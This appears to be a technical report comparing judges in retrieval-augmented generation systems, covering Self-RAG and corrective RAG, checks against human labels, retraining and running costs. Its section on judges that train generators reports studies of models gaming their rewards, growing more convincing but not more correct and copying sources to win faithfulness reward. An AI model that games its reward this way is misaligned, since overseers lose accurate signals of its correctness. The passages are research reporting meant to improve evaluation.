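Agreement on 19 of 20 examples gives a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99% for the labeller's accuracy. This rules out a labeller that is right only half the time, but it cannot distinguish one that is wrong on a fifth of examples from one that is almost never wrong. Agreement on 190 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 91% and 97%.

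A random sample also contains few irrelevant passages, which are the cases that matter most. If a fifth of the passages are irrelevant, a sample of 20 includes about four, too few to estimate how often the labeller approves an irrelevant passage.

Errors also build up along the chain. Relevance has only two verdicts, so the critic agrees with a person when it and GPT-4 are both right, or when it disagrees with a wrong GPT-4 label. If the two kinds of error are independent, this happens in about 77% of cases (0.95 × 0.802 + 0.05 × 0.198). The estimate is rough because the 95% is so uncertain.

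None of these figures covers the generator, which produces the tokens that users receive. To check those tokens, Asai and colleagues sampled 50 outputs from the PopQA and biography tests and asked annotators whether the relevance and support tokens were right. The annotators mostly agreed with the tokens. They also judged whether the answers were plausible and supported, but only for outputs that Self-RAG had not marked as irrelevant or unsupported.

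The printed examples show two problems that an average would hide. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG named Sam Harris and cited a passage about his essay *Lying*. It marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported, but the annotators rejected both verdicts. This resembles the Feilden problem, except that the confusion involves similar titles instead of a shared name.

In the other example, a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the first sentence is correct and labeled "fully supported". The next two sentences, about his birth in Moscow and his presidency of a film producers' guild, come after a "continue" token and have no support verdict. The passage mentions neither fact. The annotators rated the tokens correct, since the only support token belonged to the first sentence, but rated the answer as only partly supported. Readers would be misled if they took the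 label to cover the whole biography, so a check of Self-RAG should count missing verdicts as well as wrong ones.

### An outside test of corrective RAG's evaluator

Yan and colleagues released their evaluator, so Surya Vardhan Yalavarthi could test it with a different generator. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, the generator is Phi-3-mini, a general-purpose model with 3.8 billion parameters, and a free Wikipedia lookup replaces the paid web search. The main PopQA run, on 1,385 questions, did not use the lookup. These are its results by action:

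| Action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The evaluator's high scores are informative, since the system correctly answered most of the Correct questions and few of the others. Surprisingly, it did better on the Incorrect questions, where the evaluator rejected every passage and the generator answered from memory, than on the Ambiguous ones. The type of question explains at least some of this, because a model can often guess a country from a name but can rarely guess an author from an obscure title. Among the Incorrect questions, the system got 73% of those about countries and 55% of those about sports right, but none about authors, composers or directors.

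Yalavarthi calls the difference between the 78.1% and ordinary RAG's 51.4% an improvement of 26.7 points. But the 78.1% covers only the questions for which the evaluator gave some passage a high score, while the 51.4% covers all the questions. Ordinary RAG would probably do better on those high-scoring questions too. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same 754 questions, but the paper does not report one. Over the full set, corrective RAG scored 54.4%, a lead of 3 points. Some of that lead may come from having more text, because the ordinary system used only the top passage.

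Adding the Wikipedia lookup raised accuracy on the Ambiguous questions from 19.3% to 23.0%. Overall accuracy fell to 53.2%, although this gain alone would have raised it by about one percentage point. The paper does not explain the drop. All the results come from a single run, so small differences like these may be due to chance.

Questions about religion give the strongest reason to look beyond the score. The evaluator rated them Correct more often than any other kind of question, but the system answered only 2 of 40 correctly (5.0%). The 95% interval is about 1% to 17%, so the result is poor even allowing for the small sample. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. This is likely because the evaluator's training labels were based on page titles, and a passage can come from the right page without mentioning the person's religion. The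 scoring may also have contributed, because it matches accepted answers as text strings and could miss a different form of the same word.

The evaluator rated 88.3% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge Ambiguous, so even a complete log of its verdicts would be nearly useless. The verdicts also had little effect on the answers, as corrective RAG scored 85.2% and ordinary RAG 84.8%, a difference of about five questions in 1,172. Yalavarthi did not use the thresholds that Yan and colleagues set for this dataset, which would probably move some questions out of Ambiguous.

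### Whether the evaluator matches names or meaning

Yalavarthi also examined which words produce the evaluator's scores, using a method called SHAP. It hides words from the model in many combinations and estimates each word's contribution:

contribution of a word = average of (score with the word visible − score with it hidden)

One example uses the Feilden question. When the passage was the Wikipedia article about him, "Henry" contributed +0.150 to the score and "occupation" +0.109. When the passage was about mitochondria, "Henry" contributed −0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator's score depends mainly on whether the names in the question and passage match, and less on meaning. If so, the evaluator would be prone to approve passage B, which is about a different man with the same name.

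The evidence for this is thin. Yalavarthi analysed nine question-passage pairs, three for each action, and describes them as qualitative case studies. The mitochondria passage differs from the Feilden article in name and meaning, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. A better test would keep the name and change the meaning, by scoring the same question with A and then with B. Anyone with the released evaluator could run this test on hundreds of pairs of namesakes.

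Another example does not fit the explanation well. The evaluator gave a low score to "Who directed Titanic?" paired with a passage containing the right answer, even though the name matched. The first part of "Titanic" contributed −0.459. Yalavarthi attributes this to film titles being rare in the evaluator's training data, which the paper describes as biographical questions. But PopQA also asks about directors, authors and composers, with 90 director questions in the test set alone. The low score may instead have come from the wording of the question or something else about the question-passage pair.

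### Checking a judge against people's labels

Final answers are easier to score than the judge's decisions, but they can be a misleading measure of the judge. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) defines a generator as behaving properly if it answers correctly when the retriever has found everything needed and declines when it has not. On Natural Questions with one of the paper's retrievers, three generators each answered about 24% of questions correctly, but they behaved properly on 16%, 41% and 50% of questions. The generator that scored 16% rarely declined, so many of its right answers came without the necessary passages.

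People therefore need to label the retrieval as well as the answer. If they can label only one, retrieval is the better choice for measuring this behaviour. For a Qwen model on HotpotQA, retrieval labels alone gave 66% of the information that both kinds gave together, and answer labels alone gave 29%.

A language model can label far more cases, but its errors may distort the result. When von Däniken and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge retrieval on HotpotQA, it approved 77% of the complete sets of passages and 17% to 19% of the incomplete ones. Most sets were incomplete, so these false approvals added up. The judge reported success on 26% to 31% of questions, when the true figures were 15% to 22%. An operator can correct for this if the error rates are known:

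true rate = (reported rate − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate)

For one retriever, this gives (0.31 − 0.18) / (0.77 − 0.18), or 22%. But estimating the error rates requires human labels, and any uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. Adding 5,000 of the judge's labels to 200 human ones narrowed the 95% interval for proper behaviour only from 9.4 to 8.0 points, and the average error barely changed. Some of the false approvals may also have been reasonable, because the benchmark counted a set as complete only if it held every passage the benchmark listed.

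Human labels need checking too. Ispas and colleagues reused 400 answers that students had marked as correct or incorrect. The students agreed with each other 92% of the time, but some of the answers they marked correct contained completely different information from the reference. A judge that rightly rejected those answers would have been scored as wrong. Ispas and colleagues therefore reviewed all 400 by hand, corrected the labels and dropped one question that was too unclear for a person to answer.

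## Retraining or replacing the judge alone

Suppose a check against human labels shows that the support judge is too lenient. It marks a sentence "fully supported" whenever a reader could infer it from the passage, but the operator wants that label only when the passage states the fact outright. If a passage says that Henry Master Feilden represented Blackburn in Parliament, then "he was a politician" should be marked "partially supported" instead. How much work it takes to make the judge stricter depends largely on whether it is part of the generator or a separate model.

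### A stricter definition of "supported"

In Self-RAG, an operator who changes the definition of support has to repeat every later training step. GPT-4 first labels support again under new instructions, which it did for 11,181 examples in the original project. The critic trains on the new labels and re-annotates all 145,619 instruction-answer pairs, and the generator then trains on those pairs. Asai and colleagues trained the generator on four 80 GB A100 GPUs, making three passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 3,400 weight updates.

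The new generator may also write different answers. The procedure that builds the training text chooses passages partly by their support verdicts, so a stricter critic will reject some passages that the old one accepted. The generator then learns the same answers from different evidence. Even where the passages stay the same, one set of weights produces both the answers and the verdicts, so the operator has to retest both.

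An operator can make Self-RAG stricter about support without retraining it. The support score gives half credit for partial support, and the operator can cut that to zero. A sentence with a 0.60 probability of full support and 0.30 of partial support would then score 0.60 instead of 0.75. The operator can also give the support score more weight. But neither change helps with the Feilden sentence, because the generator has learned to label it fully supported. These changes work only if the old labels already separate the cases the operator wants to treat differently.

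Retraining a separate judge leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Corrective RAG has no support judge, so the nearest equivalent is a stricter definition of relevance that requires a passage to contain the answer, not just come from the right page. This change requires new labels and one fine-tuning run of a 0.77-billion-parameter model. An operator can retrain an adapter judge alone in much the same way.

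*Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains a model closer to a support judge, which checks whether a search agent's reasoning is faithful to the text it retrieved. In preliminary trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 8,000 examples, of which 6,000 were used for training. A later version of the judge, trained on more data, agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

| What the operator trains | Training examples | Parameters |
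|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG's critic | About 47,000 labels from GPT-4 | 7 billion |
| Self-RAG's generator | 145,619 pairs with the critic's annotations | 7 or 13 billion |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | Passages for about 12,900 questions, with labels from page titles | 0.77 billion |
| SIM-RAG's critic | One draft per question per round, with labels from known answers | 0.78 or 2.85 billion |
| The judge in *Beyond Correctness* | 6,000 labels from Claude in the first trials | 14 billion |

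These judges do different jobs, so the table's entries aren't directly comparable. The last one is also larger than either of Self-RAG's generators. With a separate judge, the operator doesn't have to retrain the generator, but training the judge may still take a lot of data and computing. SIM-RAG is among the least demanding, and Yang and colleagues say that two NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards are enough to reproduce it. They consider Self-RAG's data and computing requirements an obstacle to adapting it to new subjects.

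### A new generator

The opposite change is to keep the judge and replace the generator. Yan and colleagues ran both designs with plain Llama 2 7B, which was not trained on reflection tokens.

| PopQA accuracy | Generator trained for Self-RAG | Plain Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Corrective RAG | 59.8% | 54.9% |
| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 29.0% |
| Both combined | 61.8% | 49.0% |

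Corrective RAG loses 4.9 points and Self-RAG loses 25.9. Corrective RAG's scores with plain Llama 2 vary between experiments, but even the lowest is well above 29.0%.

Plain Llama 2 was not trained to use reflection tokens, so Self-RAG's ranking of candidate sentences is probably close to random. With this model, Self-RAG's procedure scored 0.7% on PubHealth's true-or-false questions, far below chance, while ordinary RAG scored 48.9%.

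The swap therefore shows that corrective RAG can work with a new generator without retraining, while Self-RAG cannot. It does not test which design judges better, because plain Llama 2 made no meaningful judgements.

A fairer test of Self-RAG would retrain it on the new generator. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* reports that a Self-RAG version of Llama 3 8B scored 55.8% on PopQA, the same as the Llama 2 7B version in that comparison. So retraining restores the method. However, an ordinary Llama 3 8B given retrieved passages scored 62.3% on PopQA, and it scored 56.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 42.8% for the Self-RAG version.

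Self-RAG's training may have weakened the newer model, perhaps because much of the training text comes from older models and datasets. The scoring may also favour the ordinary model, since any response that contains the answer counts as correct, which helps a model that writes more. Either way, an operator who moves an internal judge to a better generator has to check that the retraining hasn't cancelled the improvement.

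*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* overstates the evidence that corrective RAG is portable across generators. It takes the method's similar scores with Phi-3-mini and Llama 2 as a sign that the correction drives the results, but ordinary RAG's scores with the two generators were just as close, at 51.4% and 50.5%.

### Separate judges that don't transfer

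A separate judge can run with a new generator but may not suit it. Corrective RAG's evaluator already needed new thresholds for other datasets and barely separated science questions. SIM-RAG's critic is tied more closely to its generator because its labels record whether that particular generator answered correctly. If a new generator correctly answers that Feilden was a politician without searching, the old critic may still reject that first draft and trigger a search.

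Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may need retraining when the operator replaces the generator or the retriever. The practice run calls the large model once per question in each round, so 10,000 questions over four rounds require 40,000 calls before training starts. Labels that describe only the texts make these calls unnecessary, as they do for adapters.

Training a judge and a generator together can also make them dependent on each other. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* describes CoRAG, which rewards a reranker and a generator for the same right answers. The pair scored 71.3% on PopQA. When plain Llama 3 replaced the trained generator, accuracy fell to 66.3%, only 0.4 points above plain Llama 3 with an off-the-shelf reranker. On Natural Questions, the trained reranker did slightly worse than the off-the-shelf one. According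 to the paper, the generator had learned to answer well despite poor rankings, so the shared reward did little to improve the reranker.

### When the judge trains the generator

Yang and colleagues suggest that SIM-RAG's critic, besides checking answers, could supply the reward for training the rest of the system. If a judge overrates a certain type of wrong answer, training a system to score well with it makes that type more common. Researchers call this over-optimisation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), it is usually measured as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a held-out reference judge.

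Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a similar gap against known answers. Qwen3-4B solved school mathematics problems, judged its own solutions without an answer key, and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, its approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy had stayed at about 20%. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge approves and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

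approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so the danger is greatest where the generator is usually wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. When Zhou let a judge pick the best of 16 programs, the gap between the judge's approval and the results of real tests grew from 20 to 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly better than a single attempt. Self-RAG also uses its own judgments to pick among candidates, so it may favour sentences whose support it overrates, though Zhou did not test Self-RAG.

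Using a different judge did not fix the problem. When Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge, a gap of 40 points remained. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the proposed one cut its approval of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This method requires a judge that can solve the task itself, and it made the smallest judge worse in the programming test, so it probably wouldn't suit SIM-RAG's small critic.

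These tests involved no retrieved passages. Passages give a support judge firmer evidence to check claims against, but a model can also exploit them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained to write faithful long answers learned to earn reward by copying their sources, and that common defences only shifted the problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a reward that rose when a model added supported but irrelevant claims. Under such a reward, a biography of Feilden could score higher by adding facts about Blackburn. The stricter definition of "supported" would probably increase the advantage of copying, since a copied sentence meets any definition.

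*PRO-Step* (2026) describes a separate failure that shows why the operator also needs to look at final answers. After a RAG model was trained on reasoning rewritten in response to a critic's feedback, its accuracy at preferring the intended training examples rose from 81% to 91%, but its average exact match on test questions fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. The rewritten examples included responses to feedback that never appears in normal use, so the model had learned to imitate an artificial situation.

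A stronger judge may reduce over-optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training against judges that don't reason produced high rewards but poor scores from a larger reference judge. Training against judges that reason before scoring raised both the rewards and the reference judge's scores. But the reference judge was also a language model, so the trained models could have learned to exploit both judges.

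### Fixed judges and moving judges

Each update to the generator can also change an internal judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured this problem in models that create images and score their own work. The judge ranked the same pairs of good and bad examples at every stage of training. Its rankings got worse when it shared weights with the generator, while a frozen judge's rankings necessarily stayed the same. The model's own scores also diverged further from those of outside judges in all five runs with shared weights than in any of the five runs with a frozen judge.

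No one appears to have published this test for a RAG generator with reflection tokens. The original Self-RAG avoids the loop because its critic produces all the labels before the generator is trained, but an operator who kept training the generator on its own verdicts would create one. Such loops are already in use elsewhere. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model.

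The operator could save a copy of the generator as a fixed reference, but that copy would be a large, separate judge, and a small evaluator is easier to keep. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses a judge separate from the models being trained for RAG and checks the judge's reliability against human annotations.

A permanently frozen judge misses the gains that further training can bring. *J-Zero* (2026) updates the judge as the answering model improves, and the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the gains mostly on hard comparisons. *RecurSE* (2026) trained a judge alongside a checker of its work and found an advantage in sharing weights between them. With a frozen checker, progress stopped early. A separate checker with 27 billion parameters did better, but the resulting HealthBench score was 79.8%, compared with 85.9% when the judge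 and checker shared weights and improved together. Sharing weights therefore doesn't always damage a judge, but the operator needs an outside standard to check whether it has.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) provides one such standard, a fixed set of human-labeled examples that the current judge regularly rescores. Changes in the rest of the system can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores indicates a change in the judge. The method detected a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, similar to the change at the start of this section, it correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats a significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

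A fixed set of human-labelled answers can miss a drop in the judge's accuracy. Zhou froze the judge from before training and found that it approved 65% of the original model's wrong answers but 89% of the trained model's, because the answers had become more convincing. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a similar loss of agreement when users' behaviour or the kinds of cases change. Detecting either problem requires new human labels on current answers.

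| What changes | Frozen set of labelled examples | New labels on current answers |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's weights or prompt | Scores can shift | Agreement can shift |
| The generator's answers, after training against a fixed judge | No change | The judge may approve more wrong answers |
| The users' questions | No change | Agreement may fall |

With an internal judge, one update can change both the verdicts and the answers, so the operator needs both checks. If the problem is large, a modest number of new labels can be enough. With 100 wrong answers before training and 100 after, the 95% intervals for Zhou's two approval rates would be about 55–74% and 81–94%, which don't overlap.

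## What each design costs to run

An operator retrains a judge only occasionally but pays to run it on every question. Counting arithmetic operations gives a first estimate of that cost. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

### Ten passages and a short answer

Suppose a user asks a 20-token question, the retriever returns ten passages of 180 tokens each, and a generator with 7 billion parameters writes a 50-token answer. Ordinary RAG puts the question and all ten passages into one prompt. Corrective RAG first runs its 0.77-billion-parameter evaluator on the question paired with each passage. Self-RAG's generator reads each passage separately and writes a candidate sentence from each.

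| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, one prompt and answer | 20 + 10 × 180 + 50 = 1,870 | 26 trillion |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator, in addition | 10 × (20 + 180) = 2,000 | 3 trillion |
| Self-RAG, one sentence | 10 × (20 + 180 + 50) = 2,500 | 35 trillion |

A separate retrieval evaluator adds 12% to the cost of ordinary RAG. Self-RAG costs 34% more than ordinary RAG because it processes the question ten times and writes ten sentences but keeps only one or two.

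The computation Self-RAG needs rises quickly with answer length. If the answer has three 50-token sentences and the system keeps the best two partial answers, it must generate 20 continuations for the second sentence and 20 for the third, all of which also include the earlier sentences. The total is 217 trillion operations, nearly eight times the 28 trillion that ordinary RAG needs for an answer of the same length.

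These figures exclude the retriever, the instructions in the prompt, Self-RAG's few reflection tokens and attention's comparisons between tokens. Those comparisons add only about 0.9 trillion operations to the 1,870-token example in a model shaped like Llama 2 7B. The figures are for the case where Self-RAG retrieves before every sentence and recomputes the earlier text each time.

The 12% figure for corrective RAG is also based on the generator reading all ten passages, but the system normally gives it at most five strips. If each passage splits into three 60-token strips, scoring all 30 takes another 3.7 trillion operations. Processing the generator's input, now only 370 tokens, takes 5.2 trillion. Including the evaluator, the total is 12 trillion operations, less than half of what ordinary RAG uses.

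*AdaMem* (2026) reports a comparable saving from soft compression, which replaces the text of each passage with a few vectors. With 25 full passages, a query took 59.9 trillion operations and 667 milliseconds. An existing compression method, OSCAR, cut these to 15.0 trillion operations and 156 milliseconds.

A web search can cancel corrective RAG's saving. If the search returns five pages of 3,000 tokens each, the evaluator needs about 23 trillion operations to score their paragraphs, almost as many as ordinary RAG needs for the whole question.

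### Measured running times

Yan and colleagues measured the average time per PopQA question and estimated the number of operations:

| System | Time per question | "TFLOPs per token" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.363 s | 26.5 |
| Corrective RAG | 0.512 s | 27.2 |
| Self-RAG | 0.741 s | 26.5–132.4 |
| Both combined | 0.908 s | 27.2–80.2 |

The order matches the first estimate, but the gaps are wider. Corrective RAG takes 41% longer than ordinary RAG, and Self-RAG takes twice as long.

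The number of operations is a poor guide to running time because a GPU processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes an answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must read all the generator's weights, which occupy 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The A800 GPU in this test can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 50-token answer about 0.35 seconds. At the GPU's top speed, processing the question and ten passages would take about 0.08 seconds, although they account for 97% of the operations. Self-RAG can write its candidates in parallel, but the reflection tokens add steps and the system must wait for the longest candidate.

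The heading "TFLOPs per token" must be a mistake. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 0.014 trillion operations per token, so 26.5 trillion matches a whole prompt of about 1,900 tokens. Self-RAG's upper figure is almost exactly five times 26.5, as if each of five passages came with a prompt of that length. But Self-RAG puts only one passage in each prompt, and five continuations take 17.5 trillion operations in the example above. The estimate for corrective RAG looks too low, since the evaluator could process only about 450 tokens with the extra 0.7 trillion operations.

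The times leave out retrieval and data processing, including corrective RAG's web search. In the 2026 reproduction, 45.6% of PopQA questions triggered an action that includes a search. At that rate, corrective RAG becomes slower than Self-RAG once the web step takes more than about half a second.

### What reverses the ranking

Self-RAG can skip retrieval, while corrective RAG always retrieves and scores passages. When Self-RAG skips retrieval, it processes only the question and the answer, which takes about 1 trillion operations. If it skips retrieval for more than 17% of questions, its average falls below the 29 trillion operations that corrective RAG uses when the generator reads every passage. It would have to skip 68% to get below the 12 trillion that corrective RAG uses with filtered text. But the low retrieval threshold that Asai and colleagues used makes skipping less common, and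 raising it lowers accuracy on PopQA.

A generator that reads all ten passages in one prompt could judge them with 11 extra tokens, ten for relevance and one for support, instead of writing a separate continuation for each passage. This takes about 0.15 trillion operations, a twentieth of what the evaluator needs, and an adapter that reuses stored attention states needs similarly little computation. Writing the 11 tokens still takes about 0.08 seconds. A search agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning needs 7 trillion operations and about 3.5 seconds, so an internal judge can also be the slowest option.

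Long passages favour separate continuations because the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. *BERAG* (2026), which answers questions about images, processes documents separately and gives the growth in the cost of reading K documents of length D as

one prompt: K² × D²; separate prompts: K × D²

For a generator with Llama 2 7B's dimensions but a longer context window, processing ten 5,000-token documents would take about 1,360 trillion operations in one prompt and about 780 trillion in ten separate continuations. *BERAG* also had lower latency than a single prompt in tests with 50 documents, after it dropped the documents that contributed least. However, generating the answer takes more work because every continuation has to refer back to the shared part of the prompt.

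A separate judge adds little compute only if it is small. A 70-billion-parameter judge that scores the ten passages one at a time uses 280 trillion operations, more than ten times the generator's 26 trillion.

Extra search rounds can require more computation than the judge. If a critic rejects the first draft and the system adds ten more passages, the generator must process 3,670 tokens for the second draft. The two drafts together take 78 trillion operations, three times as many as accepting the first. SIM-RAG's critic rejects more than half of the correct drafts on HotpotQA, so many of its extra rounds are unnecessary. A good critic can reduce computation by stopping an agent that already has enough evidence.

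Combining steps reduces the computation needed for each round. *RCER* (2026) uses one shared analysis to select evidence and decide whether to search again. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, it used 45.7% fewer tokens than RetroRAG, another iterative system, and took 20.2% less time on average.

Memory can also limit which judge an operator can use. At two bytes per parameter, corrective RAG's evaluator needs about 1.5 gigabytes for its weights, which easily fits beside the generator. A 27-billion-parameter judge needs 54 gigabytes. Yan and colleagues' generator used over 40 gigabytes while running, so a judge of that size would not fit beside it on their 80-gigabyte GPU. The operator would have to compress a model, rent a second GPU or pay for a hosted judge.

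A hosted judge makes the user wait for another request. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* advises developers to merge sequential steps into one prompt to avoid this kind of delay. That advice favours an internal judge. The operator could instead run the generator and the judge at the same time and discard the answer if the judge rejects the passages. This avoids most of the extra wait but wastes the generator's work on every rejected set. If the judge checks the finished answer, the system can't show text as the generator writes it, so users wait longer to see anything.

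### Prices and speeds of small judges in 2026

Decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, have made hosted judging cheap. Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開 1リクエストで最大1,000問* (2026) lists prices for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Jev. EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026) gives Perplexity's prices, and IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出开放权重决策 AI 模型 Clef-omni，新增支持音频 / 视频输入* gives those for Clef, Cloudflare's family of open-weight models.

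The last column shows the cost of 1,000 questions with ten passages each at these prices, assuming one request per question and 30 tokens of instructions per passage, or 2,120 tokens in total.

| Decision model | Price per million input tokens | Judging 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider, 4 billion parameters | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Perplexity Decider, 27 billion parameters | $0.02 | $0.04 |
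| Clef-flash | $0.038 | $0.08 |
| Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.042 | $0.09 |
| OpenAI and Google | $0.10 | $0.21 |
| Clef | $0.24 | $0.51 |

Cloudflare also charges for output, but a few verdicts add very little to the cost. A low price does not mean that a judge is small. The larger Decider is among the cheapest, yet it would need about four times as many operations as the 7-billion-parameter generator in the example.

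Jev's $0.09 matters more when the generator is cheaper. At the list prices that Rao and Callison-Burch give for October 2026, answering the 1,000 questions would cost $4.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.42 with GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding reasoning tokens. Jev would add 2% to the Terra bill and 21% to the Luna bill. Removing one passage per question saves $0.36 with Terra, four times what Jev costs, but with Luna, Jev has to remove three passages per question to save more than it costs.

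In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, general-purpose judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model. The gap depends on the model used for comparison. Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs nearly five times as much as Google's decision model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Launches Gemini Decisions API for Rapid AI-Powered Evaluation*.

Hosted decision models respond in a fraction of a second. Google reports a total of 150 to 250 milliseconds, including 50 to 100 milliseconds of computing, and says that the total barely changes between one and 100 questions per request. Rao and Callison-Burch measured a median of 180 to 200 milliseconds for Jev. These delays are similar to or slightly longer than the 149 milliseconds that corrective RAG added to ordinary RAG in Yan and colleagues' test.

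An operator can also run a small decision model on its own hardware. In *Decisions Are All You Need*, Reini tested decider-2b, which has 1.9 billion parameters, on a single A10G GPU rented through Snowflake. The model took a median of 103 milliseconds per decision and cost $0.024 per 1,000 decisions with eight simultaneous users, or $0.051 with one. If each passage needs its own decision, the 1,000 questions would cost at least $0.24, compared with $0.09 for Jev. This comparison is rough because the inputs in Reini's test may differ in length from RAG passages.

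On four GPUs, the median wait rose from 115 milliseconds with one user to 1.1 seconds with 64. At that load, the service made 47.5 decisions per second, enough for fewer than five questions per second if each has ten passages.

The cheapest judge may not be the best value, because a wrong verdict can trigger another round of searching and writing, which costs far more than the verdict. In Cloudflare's tests, Clef-flash scored 39.3 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult searches, compared with 45.9 for Clef and 47.5 for Jev. In Reini's test, decider-2b got all 48 easy decisions right but only 63 of the 111 hard ones.
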